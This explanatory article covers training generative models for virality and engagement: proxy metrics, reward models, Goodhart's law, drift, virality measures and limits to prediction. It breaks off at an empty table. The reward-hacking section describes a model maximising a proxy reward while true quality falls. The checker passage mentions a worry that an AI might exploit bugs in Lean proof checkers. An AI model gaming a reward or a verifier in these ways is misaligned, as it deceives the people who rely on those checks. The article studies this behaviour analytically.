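# Measuring virality and other shifting social objectives in generative models

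## What it means to train a generative model for popularity

Generative models learn from large collections of examples to produce text, images or video. Developers mostly train them to be helpful or correct, but some train them to produce popular content, such as posts that people share or advertisements that people click. The best-known goal of this kind is *virality*, the wide spread of an item through people passing it on. To train a model for virality, someone has to count what an audience did with a post, or with posts like it, and turn the count into a training signal, because virality can't be measured from the text alone. The goal is called the *objective*, and a measurable quantity that replaces it in training, such as shares or clicks, is called a *proxy*.

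Krishnan and Evans (2025) give a small example in *RLNVR*. Their prototype, Walter, writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. For each article, they collect the posts that people have already written about it, which gives them several attempts at the same task with different outcomes. They combine each post's likes, replies and reposts into one score, giving reposts the most weight because they see a repost as the strongest endorsement. Walter then learns to write posts that resemble those with high scores.

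### From a post to an updated model

Suppose that a model like Walter publishes a post about a new research paper. A *recommender system*, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, determines how many users see the post. Recommender systems usually rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time, and return visits. A few people react, and the platform logs what they did. The developer gets one row of data, perhaps the text of the post and "3 reposts, 2 replies, 10 likes".

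That row leaves out much of what affects engagement. Krishnan and Evans point out that low engagement might mean the post was bad, but might equally mean unlucky timing, suppression by the platform's algorithm, or a topic that few people care about. High engagement might come from quality, controversy, or manipulation. They correct for one influence, the author's usual audience. Ten likes are a better result for an account with 1,000 followers than for one with 100,000, so they subtract the author's average engagement over (typically) the last five posts that contained links. Their system also records the posting time and the trending topics, but the correction uses neither.

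During training, the model writes many drafts that nobody will ever publish, and each one needs a score. Walter estimates this score by converting the draft into a list of 384 numbers that encode its meaning, comparing the list with those of all the logged posts, and multiplying each similarity by that post's past success. The largest product is the reward. A near-copy of an old hit would score very well under this rule, which is presumably why the system also penalises echoes and repetition.

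Most developers would train a *reward model* instead: a second model that predicts which output people will prefer or engage with, and whose score then guides training. The standard recipe, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, learns from pairs. It assumes that every output $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

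$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To fit a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the developer takes many pairs in which the preferred output $y_c$ and the rejected output $y_r$ answer the same prompt $x$, and minimises the average of the loss $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected output higher.

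Meta's model for writing Facebook advertisements went through the whole chain with real audiences. Advertisers on Facebook often run one advertisement with several alternative texts while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) turned old campaigns of this kind into pairs of texts and counted the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. A reward model trained to predict the click-through rate directly was worse at telling which of two similar texts would do better.

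With the reward model in hand, they moved to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here the judges were Facebook users, who had no idea that they were judging anything. The quantity to maximise was the average of

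$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\phi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model that training should not leave too far behind. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two have moved, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write advertisements that were too long.

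The reward score is only a prediction, so it can rise without audiences liking the new model better. To find out whether they do, the developer needs an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Jiang and colleagues assigned 34,849 American advertisers either to the new model or to an older one that imitated a curated set of advertisements. Over ten weeks in early 2024, the click-through rate was about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the old, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). Both groups advertised in the same weeks on the same platform, so the season and the state of the recommender system cannot explain the difference. The test did not measure how the two models would have compared a year later.

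### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the *proxy gap* as $\Delta(x, y) = r^*(x, y) - \tilde r(x, y)$, where $r^*$ is the true objective, which nobody observes, and $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward that training uses. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. *Reward hacking* occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that score well on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls.

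A proxy can look sound before training and still do this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs.

| Output | How often the untrained model produces it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Of the outputs the untrained model usually produces, the better one, A, also earns the higher reward, so anyone who checks the proxy against a sample will find that it works. The rare output C earns slightly more than A because the reward includes a spurious component on which C scores very high. A model that maximises the reward will always produce C, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 but lowers the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

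Developers still use proxies because measuring the real objective directly is usually less practical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human checking, which is too expensive to repeat for every output. The company therefore trains a model to predict the human verdict and tries not to optimise the prediction too hard. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimisation, from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model scores better on new examples too, but on a metric that never quite matched the real objective.

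### A response that depends on date, users and recommender

Popularity adds another way to fail, because a metric that was right when the developer collected the data can become wrong afterwards. Write the audience's response to an output $y$ as

$$V(y;\, t, P, R)$$

where $t$ is the date, and with it the news, jokes and formats current on that date; $P$ is the population of users, meaning who they are and in what proportions; and $R$ is the recommender system. $V$ can be whatever number the developer logs, such as reposts or clicks per view.

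The training data come from one past setting, $(t_0, P_0, R_0)$, or from a blend of past settings if the log covers several months. The reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$ takes a prompt and a text as input, but not the date, the users or the recommender. It therefore scores texts as if the old setting still held, while the finished model operates in a new one, $(t_1, P_1, R_1)$. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system, which learned from a single batch of historical data, and say that a system that kept learning from fresh results would adapt better to new trends.

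Training on pairs uses comparisons between posts, so a change in reposts is harmless if it leaves their ranking the same. This would happen if half the users went on holiday and every post got half its usual reposts. A change that alters the ranking makes the reward model out of date. A joke format that got more reposts than a plain summary in spring may get fewer by autumn, but the reward model will still score the joke higher.

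The survey's proxy gap, whose $r^*$ carries no date, can be adapted to this case. Let $S$ be the true spread of a post and $V$ the logged number, both on the same scale, with subscripts 0 for the training setting and 1 for deployment. Then

$$S_1(y) - \tilde r(y) = [S_1(y) - V_1(y)] + [V_1(y) - V_0(y)] + [V_0(y) - \tilde r(y)]$$

The first bracket is the part of the spread that is missing from the log. The second is the change in response between the two settings, usually called *drift* when the relation between content and response has changed over time. The last is the reward model's prediction error. Collecting more data from the same months reduces only the prediction error, and testing the reward model on held-out posts from those months will not reveal the other two.

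The model's own output can also change the setting. If it publishes enough posts in one format, the format becomes familiar and then stale, which changes what is current at $t$. Its posts may attract some users and drive others away, which changes $P$. And if the platform retrains its recommender system on logged responses, the responses to the model's posts go into the new $R$. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for prediction whose use changes the thing predicted. Some evidence suggests that machine-written text is already a sizeable part of what people see. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares posts by the same users, 559,149 posts in all. It used a detector that scores text from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated), and the mean score was 0.50. Many lightly edited posts or a badly calibrated detector could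 give the same mean, so it does not show that half the posts were machine-written.

### Objectives that a program can check

Much of the recent progress in language models has come from tasks where none of this arises. In one of Lambert's examples, a model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on known cases, checking for instance that it returns 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number. Most developers who train on such tasks don't use a reward model. In the notation above, $V(y; t, P, R)$ reduces to $V(y)$.

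This holds even for outputs that no person could read through. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. The same files will pass these checks next year, even if the audience changes.

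Checkers, like other software, have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people's worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. But programmers can find and fix a faulty checker, and it then stays fixed, whereas a repost count from last March can be entirely accurate and still mislead about what is popular now.

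Jiang and colleagues place click data somewhere between human preferences and checkable rewards, which is a little generous because a click-through rate measures the response of one audience at one time. Clicks are less a matter of opinion than a labeller's rating, and thousands of people contribute to each figure. But running an old advertisement again gives a new click-through rate, while a unit test gives the same result each time. Makers of social chatbots are in a similar position, working towards what *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls "ambiguous and subjective objectives".

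### Measuring virality and wanting it

People can easily confuse the question of whether the logged number measures virality with the question of whether virality was worth wanting, as Walter shows. Krishnan and Evans state the formal aim as maximising the "true quality" of posts, with engagement as a noisy signal of it. Under that aim, a post that spreads because it is infuriating is an error in the data, but if the objective is virality, the same post is a success and the data are fine. So nobody can judge how good a proxy reposts are until the developer has said what they are a proxy for.

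The advertising case belongs mostly under measurement. Jiang and colleagues note that they trained on clicks because purchases, which are what advertisers usually want, are too rare to give a steady signal. An advertiser could in principle count sales to check whether the extra clicks were worth having.

*How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* draws on Chen's work choosing objectives for the ranking systems at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Chen recalls that optimising watch time gave YouTube videos that were long for the sake of length, optimising engagement gave Facebook low-quality clickbait, and optimising favourites and replies put toxic posts at the top of Twitter's feed. These are recollections without figures, from the founder of a company that sells human ratings as an alternative. In Chen's account, the metrics always rose as intended, but it was doubtful whether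 anyone had wanted the resulting products, and counting watch time more accurately would not have settled that question.

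## Turning virality into a number

After choosing virality as the objective, a developer still has to decide which number to log, and that decision can change which posts count as successes. For example, three hypothetical posts might each link to an article, with a click defined as opening the link.

| Post | Views | Clicks | Shares | Shares the account usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
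| B | 20,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 10 |
| C | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | unknown |

### Totals, rates and baselines

The simplest measure is the total number of shares $s$ or views $v$ by some cut-off date. Post A leads on both. Totals fit the everyday meaning of "viral" fairly well, but they depend heavily on how many people had a chance to see the post. A's account has a large following, and A did slightly worse than that account's posts usually do. A post can also get many views without anyone passing it on.

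Dividing shares by views, $s/v$, removes the advantage of a large audience. A's rate is 0.5%, B's is 4% and C's is 0.2%, so B is now far ahead. But if 25 friends see a post and one shares it, its rate is also 4%, and nobody would call it viral. The rate also depends on who sees the post, since an account's loyal followers may share what strangers would scroll past.

A developer can instead subtract the account's usual result, which gives the lift over baseline:

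$$L = s - \bar{s}_a$$

where $\bar{s}_a$ is the average number of shares that account $a$ gets. A's lift is −200 and B's is +790. C's can't exceed +100 whatever its account usually gets, so B wins again. Walter, the Bluesky system, corrects for the author in this way. Dividing by the baseline instead would also put B ahead of A, but the two corrections can part ways. If A had received 2,400 shares, its lift of 1,200 would beat B's 790, although A would only have doubled its usual result while B got 80 times as much.

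The baseline is an estimate, often from only a few posts. Suppose four of the last five posts from B's account got 10 shares each and the fifth got 5,000. The average is then 1,008, which makes B a below-average post.

A baseline for the author also doesn't account for anyone else who helped spread the post. Platforms such as X and Bluesky typically credit every reshare to the original poster, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) explain in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*. If a celebrity reshared B and 750 of the celebrity's followers passed it on, the log would look the same as if B's author had persuaded all of them. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt plausible chains of resharing for samples of posts and ranked accounts by the reshares each had prompted. The correlation with the ranking from the platform's own data was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter,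 and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They do not present their reconstruction as the true one, so these figures show how much the ranking depends on the method of giving credit, but don't measure how wrong the raw data are.

### When clicks and shares pull apart

C has the most clicks, at 10,000, and the highest click rate, at 20% of views, but hardly anyone shared it. A clickbait headline can produce this result by making people curious enough to open an article that then disappoints them.

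*Did clickbait crack the code on virality?* (Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn, 2022) examined 19,386 articles from 27 publishers and found that clickbait articles got far fewer shares on Twitter than other articles. It also reports an experiment in which clickbait often made readers suspect manipulation and think less of the publisher. *The Antecedents and Rebroadcast Consequences of Clickbait* (Mukherjee, Dutta and Mani, 2019), an earlier working paper on much the same data, used headlines rated by crowd workers and matched 3,833 clickbait articles with as many others that were similar in topic, tone, title length and type of publisher. The clickbait articles averaged 75 retweets and the others 137. The working paper had no data on website traffic, so it can't show whether the clickbait headlines got more clicks.

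The result depends on what counts as clickbait. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* counted sensational features in 25,600 tweets from four news outlets and found that tweets with more of them got more likes and retweets. But according to UC Davis, the effect varied by feature. Slang, hashtags and words in capitals went with more retweets, while hyperbole, lists and hints at something the headline withholds lowered engagement. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes a similar split. People were nearly three times as likely to share posts with "rage bait" headlines as posts without clickbait, whereas headlines that teased information did poorly. Provoking anger seems to increase sharing and withholding the point of a story seems to reduce it, which would explain much of the disagreement.

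People can also share without clicking. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on teaching people to spot clickbait, cites a figure that people never opened 75% of the news links they shared. So the click count can miss most of the people who spread a story, and the share count can be a poor measure of whether anyone read it. A model that learned from clicks would imitate C, which may suit an advertiser who wants visitors but is a poor way to pursue virality.

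### The reproduction number

Shares per view records how often people pass a post on, but not whether anyone responds. Marketers borrowed a measure from epidemiology that covers both steps, the *reproduction number*:

$$R = i \times c$$

Here $i$ is the number of people whom each participant invites, on average, and $c$ is the conversion rate, the fraction of those invited who take part. If each person sends a link to five friends and one in ten opens it, $R$ is 0.5. When $R$ is above 1, each round of recipients is larger than the last, and the spread continues until it runs out of new people. When $R$ is below 1, the rounds shrink, and a starting group (or "seed") of $N$ people grows to

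$$N + NR + NR^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1 - R}$$

Watts and Peretti (2007) calculate in *Viral Marketing for the Real World* that with $R = 0.5$, an initial 10,000 people grow to 20,000 in total.

For a post, $R$ is the shares per view multiplied by the new views each share brings. The table of posts doesn't include new views per share, but we can use it to calculate the value needed for $R = 1$. Each share of B would have to bring 25 new views, each share of A 200, and each share of C 500.

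Real campaigns rarely have an $R$ above 1. In a longer version of the article, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) give figures for three campaigns from the mid-2000s that used software to track who forwarded what. A hurricane relief appeal had the highest $R$, 0.769, and grew from 7,064 people to 30,608. A detergent promotion had an $R$ of only 0.041 but reached just over a million people, because the company had started with a mailing to 960,954. The campaign with the highest $R$ was therefore not the one that reached the most people.

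A single $R$ also averages over rounds that spread at different rates. In the hurricane appeal, the sixth round was 99% as large as the fifth, but the twelfth was less than half the size of the eleventh. $R$ also depends on an accurate record of who referred whom. For seven advertisements on the Huffington Post's website, Watts and colleagues calculated an overall $R$ of 0.86 from the paid views and the extra views. The extra views included some from press coverage, so a newspaper article about the campaign would have raised $R$ even if no reader had forwarded anything.

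### The shape of the sharing tree

A post can also reach a huge audience in one step, when a celebrity posts it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, wanted to tell this kind of broadcast from a post that travels through many hands. They draw a tree in which each person who posted an item is a point, with a line to the person they got it from. *Structural virality* is the average distance between pairs of people in the tree:

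$$\nu(T) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $d_{ij}$ is the number of lines on the shortest path between persons $i$ and $j$. If 99 people all reshare directly from the author, almost every pair is two steps apart and the average is 1.98. If the same 100 people pass the item along in single file, the average is 33.7. Broadcasts stay just below 2 however large they grow.

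Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion introductions of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012, concentrating on the 219,855 trees with at least 100 people. Even among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, so many of the most shared items were barely viral, if virality means spreading through people passing an item on. The correlation between a tree's size and its structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. The number of shares is therefore a very poor guide to whether an item spread from person to person.

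Goel and colleagues note that the measure would give a high score to two separate broadcasts joined by one long chain, although most people in the tree got the item from one of two accounts. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) raises the problem that the average does not depend on where the item started. Suppose a famous account is the only one to reshare an unknown author's post directly, and 98 people then reshare it from the famous account. The tree has the same shape, and the same score of 1.98, as if the famous account had written the post.

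For training, the more serious problem is getting the tree at all. Platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, so in their data every post looks like a broadcast, and the structural virality of any widely shared post comes out near 2. Goel and colleagues inferred the missing links by assuming that people got an item from the account they followed that had posted it most recently. They put the accuracy at about 95%, helped by tweets that named their source. That assumption is much less reliable now that, according to estimates cited by DeVerna and colleagues, at least half of X's main algorithmic feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow.

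They also tested how much the guess matters by rebuilding 28,062 Twitter trees under different assumptions. For trees of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions of the same tree typically had less than a fifth of their links in common. Giving more weight to recent resharers made the trees deeper and raised their structural virality. No public record can settle which version is right, and even a platform's own logs can be ambiguous when someone sees a friend's reshare and then shares the original. Researchers still use the measure to compare groups of posts, as in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, which builds every post's tree by the same method. If the measure were used as a reward for individual posts, it would partly reflect the developer's assumptions.

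### Rank within a period

The remaining candidate compares a post with others from the same period. Its percentile rank is

$$q = 100 \times \frac{\text{posts in the period with a lower score}}{\text{all posts in the period}}$$

If A, B and C appeared in the same month, ranking them by share percentile would give the same order as ranking them by share count. The two rankings can differ when the items come from different months, because a thousand shares might be ordinary during an election but exceptional in a quiet August.

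Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used a monthly rank to ask whether AI-generated misinformation spreads more than other kinds. Their data come from X's Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to misleading posts, and comprise 66,135 pairs of a note and a post with images and 86,131 with video. They sorted the posts into AI-generated media, edited media, and genuine media with a false caption. Each post's score was the sum of its retweets, likes and replies, and they called a post viral if the score exceeded the 99th percentile for its month, with images and videos ranked separately. For each category $c$ in month $m$, they then calculated a *virality share*:

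$$V(c, m) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{viral}, m)}{P(c \mid m)}$$

The measure is a category's proportion of the viral posts divided by its proportion of all posts. A value of 1 means that the category goes viral at the same rate as posts overall. AI-generated media averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for video, compared with 1.02 and 1.13 for edited media and 0.91 and 0.97 for falsely captioned media. If 16% of a month's image posts were AI-generated, a value of 1.56 would mean that about 25% of the viral image posts were AI-generated.

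The monthly threshold corrects for changes that affect all posts alike, such as growth in the number of users or a month of heavy news. With one threshold for the whole period, most viral posts might come from a few busy months, and a category common in those months would look more viral than it was. Dividing by $P(c \mid m)$ corrects for how common each category is. AI-generated posts became much more common over the period, so they would otherwise have gained viral posts simply because there were more of them.

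The threshold classes one post in a hundred as viral every month, so $V$ can't show whether misinformation as a whole reached more people in 2025 than in 2023. A post that just passes the threshold counts the same as one with fifty times the score. The ranking also doesn't adjust for account size, and AI-generated posts may have come from larger accounts.

Each month's sample is also small. Spread over the 33 months of the analysis, the image data average at most about 2,000 pairs a month, so about 20 fall in the top 1%. If 16% of posts are AI-generated, proportional representation would put about three AI-generated posts among those 20, and a virality share of 1.56 would put five. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge the month-to-month volatility and base their argument on AI-generated posts being over-represented in most months.

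A larger reservation is that the score adds likes to retweets, even though liking a post doesn't share it. When Chrysidis and colleagues compared the signals separately, AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes, while falsely captioned ones drew relatively more retweets and replies. The 1.56 is therefore good evidence that AI-generated images attract disproportionate engagement, but weaker evidence that people share them disproportionately.

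### Heavy tails

Most posts get almost no response and a few get an enormous one, a pattern statisticians call *heavy-tailed*. On Twitter, Goel and colleagues found an average tree size of 1.3 people, including the person who started it. About one item in 4,000 reached 100 people, one in 100,000 reached 1,000, and one in a million was a "viral hit".

The average of a small sample of such data depends on whether the sample happens to include a hit. The seven Huffington Post advertisements gained 188,669 extra views, or about 27,000 each, but one of them accounted for 140,088. Without it, the average falls to about 8,100, and the campaign's $R$ drops from 0.86 to 0.65.

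In the working paper's clickbait data, articles averaged 145 retweets with a standard deviation of 527, and the average gap between matched clickbait and other articles was 62. With 100 articles of each kind, the standard error of that gap would be roughly $527\sqrt{2/100}$, or 75 retweets, which is larger than the gap. A developer who compares two styles of post on 100 examples each could therefore easily pick the worse one. With 3,833 articles of each kind, the standard error falls to about 12.

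Collecting more data helps less than usual. For ordinary quantities, such as people's heights, four times as much data halves the typical error of an average. But if the chance of exceeding a size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the average exists but the variance is infinite, and the typical error for a sample of $n$ shrinks only as $n^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$. Goel and colleagues' figures for 100 and 1,000 people imply an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 over that range, because trees ten times as large were 25 times rarer. Halving the error would then take about 11 times as much data. Audiences are finite, so the pattern must stop at some size, but it can hold well beyond the sizes seen in a small sample.

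The usual remedy is to shrink the large values. To compare likes with retweets and replies, Chrysidis and colleagues replaced each count $s$ with $\log(1 + s)$, then measured how many standard deviations the result lay from that month's mean. Percentile ranks have a similar effect, and so does training on pairs, where only the order of the two posts counts. A developer can also estimate a post's value from several signals, so that one unusually high share count matters less.

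Shrinking the large values changes the objective, however. Suppose one style of post always gets 100 shares, and another gets 20,000 shares one time in 100 and none otherwise. The risky style averages 200 shares, but the safe style has the higher average logarithm (4.6 against 0.1) and gets more shares in 99 out of 100 paired comparisons. A reward model trained on those pairs would steer the generator towards the safe style, even though it never goes viral.

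## How much of a post's success its content can predict

A reward model could predict virality badly even if the developer has settled on a measure of it and trends, users and the recommender system haven't changed since the developer collected the data. This is because the same post may spread widely one time and hardly at all the next. It is rarely possible to tell from logs how often this happens, since they normally hold only one history for each post. Measuring it requires releasing the same items to several separate audiences and comparing the results.

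### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created MusicLab, a website offering 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults, could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

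They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and colleagues then calculated each song's share of the downloads in each world and took the average difference between worlds as its unpredictability:

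$$u_i = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs of worlds.

Some difference between worlds would arise even if nobody influenced anybody, because the average song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first run. To estimate this chance difference, the researchers repeatedly split the people who had chosen alone into two random halves of about 700. In both runs, a song's share differed more between worlds than between these halves, and the ranked list made the worlds differ more than the grid did. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone, in both runs.

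If the first few visitors happened to like a song, its higher download count attracted more listeners, so a small chance advantage could grow. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose without seeing others' choices. By this measure, the best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

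Because the site assigned people at random, this is strong evidence that social influence makes success depend more on luck. The comparison between the grid and the ranked list is weaker evidence, since 36% of the participants in the first run were female and 74% in the second. The experiment also doesn't measure how much luck there is on a real platform. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside their website, where marketing and media attention also have an effect.

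### Luck and missing information

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to put a number on it for Twitter. They start from the point that a prediction can fail for two reasons. The forecaster may lack data or a good enough model, which more work could fix, or the outcome may be partly random, which no amount of work could fix. They write success as $s = f(q) + \varepsilon$, where $q$ stands for everything stable about the post and its author, including its appeal in context, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. For a forecaster who knew $q$ and $f$ perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance would be

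$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

$R^2$ is the fraction of variance that a model explains and is unrelated to the reproduction number $R$. A real model only estimates $q$ and $f$, so its $R^2$ is normally below the ceiling.

Their data were 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week, using only information available before each tweet.

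| Information used | Variance in retweets explained |
|---|---|
| Content, including the link's past success | well below 5% |
| Basic facts about the author, such as follower count | nearly 20% |
| Author's past success added | 42% |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | 48% |

The best model explained less than half of the variance, and nearly all of that came from who was posting. A generator can only change what the post contains, so the low figure in the first row is the relevant one.

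This result probably understates the role of content, though. The content features were coarse, such as the website, the subject area and the topic of the linked page's title, and the models did not use the tweet's wording. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the link's past success hardly improved the predictions. That feature is the average number of retweets received by the last 200 tweets with the same link, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge an article. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that $R^2$ is sensitive to outliers, which are common in retweet counts.

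To estimate the ceiling on prediction, they simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where the forecaster could know everything except chance outcomes. When all posts had the same reproduction number, set to match the average cascade on Twitter, knowing who started each cascade explained 93% of the variance. The ceiling fell to 60% when they let the reproduction number vary by 15% around an average of 0.2, even though the forecaster still knew every post's exact number.

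This is odd at first sight, because more variety should give the forecaster more to work with. Martin and colleagues think the likely reason is that variety brings in more infectious posts, whose cascades are larger and also much less predictable. We can see the effect in the simplest model of a cascade, in which each person passes the post to a random number of others (following a Poisson distribution) with average $R$. Starting from one person, the average final size is $1/(1-R)$, as in the earlier formula for a seed group, and the variance is

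$$\frac{R}{(1-R)^3}$$

Raising $R$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the mean from 2 to 10, but the variance from 4 to 900. If half of the posts had $R = 0.5$ and half had $R = 0.9$, knowing each post's $R$ would explain only about 3% of the variance.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the reproduction number, and small errors in the estimate cause proportionally larger errors in the predicted size. If the true $R$ is 0.8, the expected size is 5, but an estimate of 0.7 gives 3.3 and an estimate of 0.9 gives 10. In the simulations with an $R$ of 0.3, the explained variance fell from 80% to under 60% when the typical error in the estimate grew from 20% to 30% of $R$.

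Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably not far above their 48%. That is plausible, but their simulated network is much simpler than Twitter, and information that nobody has collected may explain some of what looks like luck. In another set of simulations, Ormerod and Evans (2010, *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*) explained 32% to 46% of the variance on average, mostly from how easily people near a cascade's starting point could be persuaded. A platform might be able to estimate that, but it isn't a property of the post either.

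### Predictions that use early spread

Other researchers have reported much better predictions. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) predicted well whether cascades of reshared Facebook photos would keep growing, and their predictions of relative growth improved as they observed more reshares. In *SMTPD*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 282,000 YouTube posts for 30 days and predicted the number of views per day on a scale where each step is a doubling. Their average error on day 30 was 1.56 steps (a factor of about 3) without the first day's views and 0.73 steps (a factor of about 1.7) with them.

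Early counts help predict a post's success because they already reflect some of the luck involved. According to Ormerod and Evans, a later analysis of the MusicLab data found that social influence, which makes success harder to predict beforehand, can make it easier to predict soon after the start.

A generator writes a post before anyone has seen it, so it can't use early engagement counts. Martin and colleagues call predicting from these counts "peeking" and summarise the reasoning as "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today", which gives a writer nothing to imitate. Xu and colleagues tried replacing the real first-day figure with a predicted one, and the error on day 30 was 1.555, compared with 1.551 when they left the figure out entirely. Early counts can help a developer decide which published posts to promote, or supply a training label sooner, but that label includes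 whatever luck the post had on its first day.

Even without data from the first day, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the YouTube posts was 0.85. The model's inputs included each uploader's follower count, and its logarithmic scale reduced the weight of extreme hits, which helps explain the apparent contradiction with the Twitter results. Predicting that a famous channel will get more views than an unknown one is much easier than predicting which of the famous channel's videos will do best.

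In *Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Model Social Media Virality*, Koong and Karniadakis (2026) predict something even narrower, the shape of a post's growth over time. They recorded the likes, comments, reposts and quote posts that posts on X received each hour, and divided each running total by the post's highest total, so every curve climbs to 1 whether the post received 25 responses or 17,189. They fitted growth equations to the curves of 348 posts and tested them on 86 others. The predicted curve was close to the real one (a mean squared error below 0.01) for 64% of the test posts, compared with 44% for the best conventional growth model.

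The study explicitly predicts the shape of a post's growth, not its size. The calculation also uses growth in the first hour, and it starts from the fraction of the final total that the post already has when tracking begins, which nobody can know until the post has stopped growing. The study may help explain how attention builds up and fades, but a generator can't use it to predict which of two drafts will spread further.

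### Choosing between headlines for one article

The best recent evidence that content matters comes from headline tests. For each article, the American publisher Upworthy showed visitors one of several combinations of headline and image, chosen at random, and counted clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results as *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which covers 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. The randomisation was faulty between June 2013 and January 2014, which affected 22% of the tests, according to the archive's website.

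Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used the archive to compare models that had learned from clicks with general models that only answered a question about them. They left out the faulty period, trained on tests created before 1 October 2014, and tested the models on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. Both headlines in a pair had appeared with the same article and image. The models had to pick the one with the higher click rate, so guessing would be right half the time.

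| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
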